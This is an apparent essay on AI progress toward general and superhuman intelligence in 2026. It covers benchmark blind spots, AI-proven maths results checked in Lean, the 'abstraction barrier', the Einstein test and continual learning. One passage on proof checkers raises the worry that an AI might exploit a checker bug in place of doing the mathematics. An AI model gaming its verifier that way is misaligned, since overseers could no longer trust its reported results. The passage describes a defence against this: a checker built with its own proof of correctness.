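Even a small error rate makes a long run of correct answers less likely. If Astra's mistakes were random, its 97.8% accuracy on single tries would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. It does better because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always fails and half from questions that it sometimes gets right.

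The 86% is hard to compare with human performance. People answered only the original question in each family, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were random, they would get four such questions right in a row about 68% of the time. The selection also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models had failed it and at least three of four people had solved it. The exam therefore shows that models have blind spots, but not that they are less reliable than people overall.

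Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models most often misjudge a position or direction, or miscount objects. People showed the opposite pattern, making the fewest mistakes on pictures and the most on mathematics and logic. Extra reasoning greatly improved ARC scores but hardly helps on these visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical tasks but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

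Other work points to perception too. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in AI models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game in different forms. Given the grid as a list of numbers, the model failed after more than 200 actions. Given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a description of the scene and the ability to write code, it needed six. People need about ten. Banwait ran each version only once, but the large differences suggest that some apparent failures of reasoning begin when the model can't make out what is on the screen.

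### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that such gaps alone do not count against general intelligence. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but hold that any way of combining so many goals and environments into one score is arbitrary. They call AI a "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern. People fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a being that doesn't, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test or ARC, does not establish broad ability.

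People have weaknesses that current models don't. In *FlowBench* (2026), participants judged how a scene would look after something in it had moved. When the movement changed which object was nearer, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category on real images, but people did better on simulated images than every model not trained for the task.

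A model that miscounts partly hidden keys could still be AGI, because it could match a typical person at most intellectual tasks. ASI is more demanding because the comparison is with a large organisation, where people check one another's work. Copies of one model would share its blind spots, and different models may share them too. In one family of Kelly and colleagues' questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a second AI would often have missed the first one's mistake. Tools might help, since a model can pass an image to separate counting software.

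Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the gaps to last as long as AI and brains work differently. They think AI with a mixture of superhuman abilities and odd deficits is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything. Recent progress on visual tasks gives some reason to doubt this. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, the consistency score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. AI's different design may explain why it makes unfamiliar mistakes, but it doesn't follow that those mistakes will remain common. If AI did become better than people at every task, it would rank above them however the tasks were weighted.

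## AI mathematics and the Einstein test: can machines form new concepts?

The ARC puzzles require only ideas that most people already have, but a machine might also need new ideas to outperform whole research fields. Mathematics is a good place to look for such ideas, because in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

### From multiplication to Millennium problems

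In 2023, language models were still bad at arithmetic. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of its answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning soon changed this. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal.

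Olympiad problems have known answers, but language models have also resolved open problems. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the first fairly famous one was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model resolved it in May 2026. In July, OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture in an hour, though it had been told to spend at least eight. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Anthropic's Fable model, working alone, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture the same month.

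Even non-specialists noticed the next three results. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. In October, a proof from an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions of computer science. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

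### Why mathematics suits AI

Lean, the language in which a computer can check a proof, has been important to most of these results. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The text before `:=` states that adding two whole numbers in either order gives the same total. The text after it is the proof, which here just cites an earlier theorem. If the statement were a + b = a, Lean would reject the proof.

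Automatic checking helps in two ways. During training, reinforcement learning can reward every valid proof without human review. During a search, failed attempts do little harm. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker can find it without anyone having to read thousands of failures. But more attempts don't help if a proof needs an idea that the model cannot form, because each attempt then has no chance of success.

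The checker has to be reliable too. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and mathematicians also run other checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen one do so unprompted, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it is correct.

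Few other fields have anything like this. Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. It is also uncertain whether the results will speed up AI research. Even within mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it contains a new concept or whether anyone will find that concept useful.

### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and a human technique

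The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. In 1934, Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest, if a smooth outside force acts on it. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti. It gets faster as it shrinks, in such a way that its total energy stays finite. The work went as follows:

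1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, with many agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups.
2. They gave some groups the task of proving that flows always stay smooth, and others the task of proving that they can break down.
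3. They also tried easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction).
4. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to other groups.
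6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), roughly as much text as a million books. The computing cost several million dollars, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. People chose the problem, noticed which line of work was going well and moved ideas between groups. By OpenAI's account, they did not supply the proof's mathematical steps.

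However, the main idea was largely human. Quanta Magazine reports that the agents relied heavily on a technique developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had just solved a version of the Euler problem with the help of AI, also relied heavily on it. The technique builds a flow from an infinite series of layers. Tao (2026) describes each new layer as a small, rapidly varying correction that the slower parts of the flow amplify until it dominates.

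Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already produced singularities this way, but only with a force that was not smooth. Adding up ripples shows why smoothness is hard to achieve. Suppose each ripple is half as long as the one before. If it is also half as high, its slopes are just as steep, and the sum of all the ripples has no definite slope. If it is a quarter as high, the sum has a slope but no definite curvature. For the sum to be smooth, the heights have to shrink faster than any fixed ratio. The AI systems appear to have supplied this last step, a cascade whose total force is smooth.

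That was remarkable, and experts had not managed it. But it extended a human technique and did not introduce a new kind of mathematics. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to prove a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Their proof also followed a known strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as one of the expected paths.

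The answer has little practical use, since engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work, but mathematicians hoped to learn something from solving the problem. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a mathematician trying to learn from the written version may be studying a different argument.

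### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are. It predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the places where what is now called the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of these places, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If the hypothesis is true, the error below a million is at most about 550, and a similar limit holds for larger numbers.

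Torres reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, repeatedly guiding it with expert knowledge, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

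The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people ran the code successfully. Two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step.

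The checks show that the hypothesis is true, but not why. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. The difference matters for whether machines can form new concepts, because a new connection alone could be enough for a proof. After a first look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Both descriptions suggest an enormous combination of existing tools. The proof could still contain new concepts, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to find new ideas in it.

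An earlier result is a stronger candidate for a new idea. In August, a team at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it proved something else about the zeta function. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that this seemed to supply a real new idea. Anthropic described the result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas. Both descriptions can be true, because mathematicians often use the word "idea" for something much smaller than a new concept.

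### Two refuted assumptions and a long search

In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, for example, −7, 1 and 6 do. The usual method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They had also assumed that the exponent could not go below 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places, which usually takes about *n*³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

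The new 3SUM method has little practical benefit. All else being equal, it would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the saving reached half. But the result matters for what AI can discover, because it contradicted a belief that underlay a large body of specialist research. A model that only repeated the consensus in its training data would probably not have searched for such a method, although overturning an accepted belief does not require a new concept.

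The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a contrasting example. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. One solution in fractions is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent at this point meets the curve again at *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000, which is another solution. Repeating constructions of this kind produces every solution in fractions from the first one, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

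The highest known rank rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the systems engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the old record in days. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, people using AI then searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32, but all the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks settling this would require a genuinely new idea, and there is no sign that any person or machine has one.

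Three months without a new idea is weak evidence of a permanent limit, particularly since human experts had not found a new idea in 20 years. But it does show that a huge increase in search can fail to produce progress on a conceptual question.

### The abstraction barrier

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. But chess players take the pieces and the goal as given, while mathematicians also invent the objects they study and decide which questions are worth asking.

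Genewein and colleagues, who include Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind, discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. People begin with experience, divide it into concepts such as force or temperature, and then write about the world in those terms. A model trained on that writing gets the concepts ready-made. It can combine them in new ways, but it may be unable to divide up the world differently.

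The history of heat illustrates an ability that AI may lack. Melting ice absorbs heat but stays at 0°C until it has all melted, which puzzled anyone who thought heat and temperature were the same thing. Around 1760, the chemist Joseph Black resolved the puzzle by distinguishing the two. A model trained on everything written before then would have learned a language that blurred the distinction. To reproduce Black's step, it would have to identify the existing concepts as the problem instead of looking for a cleverer way to combine them.

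If the barrier exists, it would not necessarily prevent AGI, because a typical person never invents a concept as important as Black's. It would be a greater obstacle to ASI, and removing it might take a paradigm shift, such as training on raw measurements instead of human descriptions. Even that might not be enough, since a network can predict how planets move without having learned the law of gravity.

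The hypothesis depends on what counts as "fundamentally new". In Lean, every definition is built from earlier ones, down to a few basic rules. A group, which mathematicians use to study symmetry, is a collection of things with a way of combining them that obeys a few simple conditions. Each part of this definition was familiar before anyone put them together. In this sense every mathematical concept is a combination of old ones, and nothing prevents a machine from writing it down. The difficulty is recognising which of the countless possible combinations are worth naming.

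That gives a practical way to look for new concepts in AI proofs. A definition is valuable if it makes many later arguments shorter. If Alpöge's 17 million lines contain a definition that Mathlib lacks, and mathematicians find that it simplifies proofs of unrelated theorems, it would be hard to deny that AI had helped form a new concept.

Chess offers some evidence that machines can form useful concepts without people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that appeared in its own games but not in human ones. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. AlphaZero learned only from playing itself, so this result doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which concerns systems trained on human concepts. But leading language models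 also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards a valid proof whether or not its concepts are human. This training could in principle get them past the barrier in fields where a computer can score the results.

### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on text written by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. He has made a similar point about AlphaGo, which found new moves in Go but did not invent a game as good as Go.

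The cut-off date greatly affects what the test measures. By 1911, Einstein had already published special relativity, which changed the concepts of space and time, and the insight that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The mathematics of curved space was decades old. A model trained on this material would still have to realize that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. That would be extraordinary, but much of the conceptual change would already be in its training data.

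With a cut-off before 1905, the model would have to find special relativity first, though some of the equations would already be available. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published formulas in which moving objects have their own "local time", but he treated this as a mathematical device. Einstein proposed that local time is what clocks measure, so two observers can disagree about whether events happen at the same moment. To pass, the model would have to explain what Lorentz's formulas mean about time as well as write them down.

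One advantage of general relativity as a test is that a model could check its theory against evidence available in 1911, much as an AI mathematician checks a proof in Lean. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, and general relativity gives this number without any adjustment. Matching the number would not prove the model's theory, but it would help the model to tell a good idea from many bad ones.

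### Models trained on old text

Researchers have begun to train models on historical text, though so far only small ones:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Hla's model (2026) | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B (2025), earliest version | 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie (2026) | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

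Only Hla's model has a cut-off early enough for both relativity and quantum physics, and Hla trained it to see whether it could arrive at either. When Hla described the results of important experiments, the model sometimes proposed that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region. These statements are striking, but they are not theories, because the model did not derive the equations and predictions a physicist would need.

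Researchers in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B for historians studying how people thought in the past. Its earliest version could attempt general relativity, with the advantage of two more years of Einstein's papers. Talkie could not, because its training data run to 1930 and include both theories. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, who built talkie, tested its originality differently. They showed it a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after its cut-off, and asked it to write new ones. It mostly managed only very simple programs. In one case, it was given a program that encoded a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change was small, but it required talkie to understand how to reverse the encoding in a language missing from its training data.

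Keeping later knowledge out of such models is hard. A library may list a book under its original date even though the scan includes a modern introduction or footnotes. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and its aftermath despite its developers' filters. A stray paragraph about relativity would undermine the Einstein test far more than a mention of a later president undermines a historical chatbot.

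Modern ideas can also leak in after pretraining, because developers often use a modern model to write practice conversations or grade answers. The experimenter's questions can reveal part of the answer. An experimenter who asks what would follow if the speed of light were the same for everyone has already supplied one of Einstein's two starting principles. And if a model produces 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks the one that resembles relativity, the physicist has made part of the discovery. A fair test would have to fix the questions in advance and let the model choose its own best theory, using only the evidence of the time.

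### What a pass or a failure would show

A clean pass on the Einstein test would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, because the model would have learned its concepts from people who believed in absolute time or in gravity as a force, and then replaced those concepts. But this would still be one case in one field. Physics has precise measurements and a long tradition of elegant equations, so a model that reinvented relativity might have no comparable insight into economics or biology.

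A failure would show much less, at least with today's historical models. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 60 times as many as talkie's developers used. A model trained on as little text as talkie may be too weak to follow relativity even when someone explains it. Researchers could test for this by training a model of the same size on an equal amount of modern text. If that model couldn't follow the theory either, the historical model's failure wouldn't be evidence about whether machines can form new concepts.

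There may never be enough old text to train a model as capable as the leading ones of 2026. Researchers could instead remove one modern discovery from a much larger dataset, but they would also have to remove everything that depends on it. For relativity, that would include most of modern physics and explanations of how satellite navigation works. Easier tests with old text would also help. If a model trained on text up to 1900 could anticipate many of the smaller discoveries of the next decade but never the largest ones, that would fit the idea of a barrier much better than a general failure would.

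Failing the test would also leave open whether a system is an AGI. Thousands of physicists had the same facts as Einstein and didn't find general relativity, yet nobody doubts that they had general intelligence. The Einstein test is closer to a test of ASI, because an entire research field produced the theory, even if one member did most of the work.

### Discovery by recombination

Many human discoveries also recombine existing ideas. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection combined his knowledge of how breeders select animals with Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food. Einstein took the mathematics of curved space from Bernhard Riemann and others, with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann. If human genius works largely by finding the right combination, AI's reliance on existing ideas is not evidence of a limit that humans lack. The proofs of 2026 show that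 AI can find combinations that experts missed.

That reply is persuasive for mathematics, but less so for the heat example. Darwin and Einstein also had to see that an accepted way of describing the world was wrong, and combining accepted ideas doesn't automatically reveal this. The 3SUM result shows that AI can overturn an accepted belief when it can prove the opposite. Nobody has shown that it can replace an accepted concept, where there is nothing to prove and the only argument for the new concept is that it turns out to be more useful.

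AI might also outperform people without crossing the barrier. The Navier–Stokes search cost several million dollars, and Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a search that costs $4 million in 2026 would cost about $1,000 in 2032. Researchers could then use AI's existing abilities to run a search on nearly every open scientific problem that has a checkable answer.

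An ASI has to outperform a research field that has ten years to work on a problem. Most fields go ten years without a change as deep as relativity, so a machine that was superb at combining known concepts but couldn't form new ones might outperform the field on nearly every problem. It would fall short on problems that require a concept nobody has yet, and researchers usually can't tell which problems those are until somebody finds the concept. Few people expected AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, while data on 10¹⁹ elliptic curves have not settled whether their ranks have a limit.

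## Continual learning: the breakthrough most often named as missing

Even experts rarely replace a scientific concept, but people learn smaller things at work every day and retain them. Current AI models mostly don't. When researchers list what AGI still needs, they name this gap more than any other. Demis Hassabis, who was then running Google DeepMind, included it in every such list he gave in early 2026.

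### Hassabis's list

At Davos in January, Hassabis said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of what a model reads, and better long-term reasoning and planning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He also called models of the physical world essential, because long-term plans depend on predictions. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes some of the same remarks but adds learning from only a few examples to the list.

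Hassabis's list changed over the next few months. In February, at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), he left out memory and named true creativity and consistency, according to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). By consistency he meant that a model able to win a mathematics medal shouldn't fail at simple sums. In April he included memory again and kept consistency, according to Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. Only continual learning and long-term reasoning or planning were on the list every time.

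Hassabis gave these answers on stage, so the differences between them may mean little. The change in his confidence is more interesting. In January he leaned towards thinking that big new ideas were necessary, but by April he put the chance at about 50-50 and thought gradual improvement of existing techniques might be enough. In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) still listed continual learning and memory as obstacles, although Hassabis now expected AGI sooner. His definition of AGI also includes matching the highest human creativity, so a breakthrough it requires might not be needed to match a typical person.

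### An assistant that forgets by Tuesday

Suppose an AI assistant keeps a company's accounts. On Monday it records customer refunds as expenses, and the accountant explains that this company subtracts them from sales. The assistant gets refunds right for the rest of the session because the correction is now in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty context window and unchanged parameters, and the assistant makes the same mistake.

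A new employee would need to hear the rule only once. By summer they would also have learned hundreds of things nobody had explained, such as which suppliers always send their invoices late.

The obvious solution is to train the model on Monday's correction overnight. This can damage what it already knows.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

A neural network spreads everything it has learned across the same parameters, also called weights. Training on a new example changes whichever weights reduce the error on that example, even if older answers depended on them. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem back to experiments from 1989.

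A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show it. The network multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. It has learned to answer 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0, and now it has to learn to answer 3 when they are 1 and 1.

| | *a* | *b* | Old lesson (should be 1) | New lesson (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new lesson | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
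| After ordinary training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After training that protects *a* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ordinary training raises both weights equally because both contribute equally to the new answer, and this makes the old answer wrong. A better solution exists, but training on the new answer alone does not favor it.

Large networks forget too, even though they have far more weights to spare. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for training language models on feedback from their use, cites research in which larger models forgot more. That research covered models of one to seven billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the largest ones.

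### Protecting important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy called elastic weight consolidation in 2017. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

Total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of a weight and vᵢ is its value after the old task. Fᵢ measures how much the network's old answers depend on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge overall. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more. In the example, *a* has a stiff spring and *b* has none, because the old lesson multiplied *b* by zero. Training therefore leaves *a* alone and raises *b* to 2.

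The method stores two extra numbers for each weight and keeps no old data. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, those numbers take up about four terabytes, twice the size of the model.

Elastic weight consolidation becomes less effective as lessons accumulate. Once the small network has learned both lessons, both weights matter, and it can't learn to answer 5 to the inputs 0 and 1 without losing some of what it learned before. The formula also treats each weight separately, although weights act together. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on a series of Atari games, it kept its skills much better than an ordinary network but didn't match separate networks trained on one game each. The method also makes it harder to replace knowledge that is out of date. If the company changes its refund rule, the penalty on changing important weights hinders the correction.

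### Replaying old data

Another remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, so that any change that spoils an old answer counts as an error. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program relied on this method. Hassabis, who studied memory in the brain for his doctorate, compares it to how the brain replays important episodes during sleep.

Replay requires storing old examples and paying to train on them again. Nobody could replay all of a leading model's training data every night, so developers have to choose a sample, and skills missing from the sample can fade. Users' conversations may also be too private to keep. A model can instead generate the examples itself, but then its existing mistakes go into the training too.

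Developers often combine replay with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a typical adapter might have 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million. A company could have its own adapter, and removing it would restore the original model exactly. But an adapter generally learns less than a model does when all its weights are trained, and further training can still overwrite what the adapter learned earlier.

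### A year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how well this works over long periods. Two small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly on a simulated shopping site. A judge decided which attempts had gone well. Each night, training adjusted an adapter using those attempts and the 150 most recent training examples. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some lasting a year.

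Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried using a separate model to read the users' reactions. One version mistook polite disappointment for approval, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night of training. A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, the results in four of its five lives stayed close to those achieved with a judge that knew the true outcome. By day 60 they had declined to the level of self-judging because the lessons, though still accurate, were too few.

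In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and 80% of the lessons it learned were failures they had thanked it for. Across 97 of the two-week shopping lives, a higher share of failures among the lessons strongly tended to go with a worse final result (rank correlation −0.81).

A system that learns at work therefore has to avoid forgetting and also identify which experiences are worth learning from. AlphaZero, which Hassabis cites as an early success at this kind of learning, received the result of every game it played, but an accounting assistant may get no sign of a mistake until an audit. Larger models would probably evaluate their own work better than Kongsilp's did, but they would still lack the same information.

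### Keeping lessons outside the network

A system can also store the lesson as text and leave the model's weights unchanged. This avoids catastrophic forgetting, and people can read and correct the lesson.

The simplest version is a longer context window that holds the whole history of the work, including mistakes and trivia. The model then has to find the relevant part each time. Hassabis calls this brute force. He told Y Combinator that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video, so an eight-hour working day would need about 24 million.

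Written notes take up much less space, since a lesson like "subtract refunds from sales" is only a few words long. But the model has to recognise the lesson, write it down correctly and apply it later. Some skills are also hard to put into words. A page of advice on spotting clients who are about to leave would not make a beginner as good at it as a colleague with ten years' experience.

Retrieval stores many records outside the context window and fetches the ones that seem most relevant to the current task. This can cover years of work with little compute per request, but it fails when the useful record doesn't resemble the request. A search for "refund" might miss a message that says "when customers send things back, take it off the top line".

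*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names. The agent scores better if it needs fewer searches, so it benefits from remembering what the names mean. Halfway through, some of the names change.

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions:

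Gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 25%. The best system's gain was about that large.

| Type of memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Condensed history (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
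| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats purpose-built memory systems. It did beat the notepad and the playbook, but retrieval matched it with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error for Claude Sonnet's top two results overlap. The test also favours full history because each series has only tens of tasks, whereas a year of a worker's tasks wouldn't fit in the context window. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them, which is more a failure of judgement than of storage.

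The more recent *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional projects, each with five levels that build on one another. In one, an agent lists the bug fixes that affect a computer chip, then must use the list in later levels to test the chip, repair it and write a notice for customers. The 17 combinations of model and software tested could keep notes throughout, but their weights stayed fixed. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels when it could revise each failed submission once. It finished 28 of the 120 projects.

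This is weaker evidence about learning than it appears. Agents that fail a level can't attempt the rest of the project, and every remaining level counts as a failure. To pass a level, a submission must also satisfy every item on a checklist of about 27 items. An agent that got each item right 98% of the time, independently, would pass only 58% of levels even if its memory were perfect. Nobody ran the same agents with their notes erased between projects, so the scores don't show how much the notes helped.

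### What products do in late 2026

The main commercial agents store lessons as text. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex use set routines to save memories and reusable skills, though the agent has some freedom to choose what to keep. In January, Google released Personal Intelligence, a feature that gives its Gemini assistant access to a user's own data. Hassabis called it "baby steps" and told Kantrowitz that ideally the model itself would change over time, a technique that "has not been cracked yet".

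Some products do update weights frequently. The company behind the programming tool Cursor announced in 2025 that it was retraining its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. This works because completions are short and programmers accept or reject them within seconds. It also produces one model for all users, not a model adapted to a particular company.

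The accounting assistant may therefore remember the refund rule on Tuesday if it saved a note. The disagreement is about whether thousands of such notes amount to the experience of a good employee.

### Patel and Sutton: why notes may not be enough

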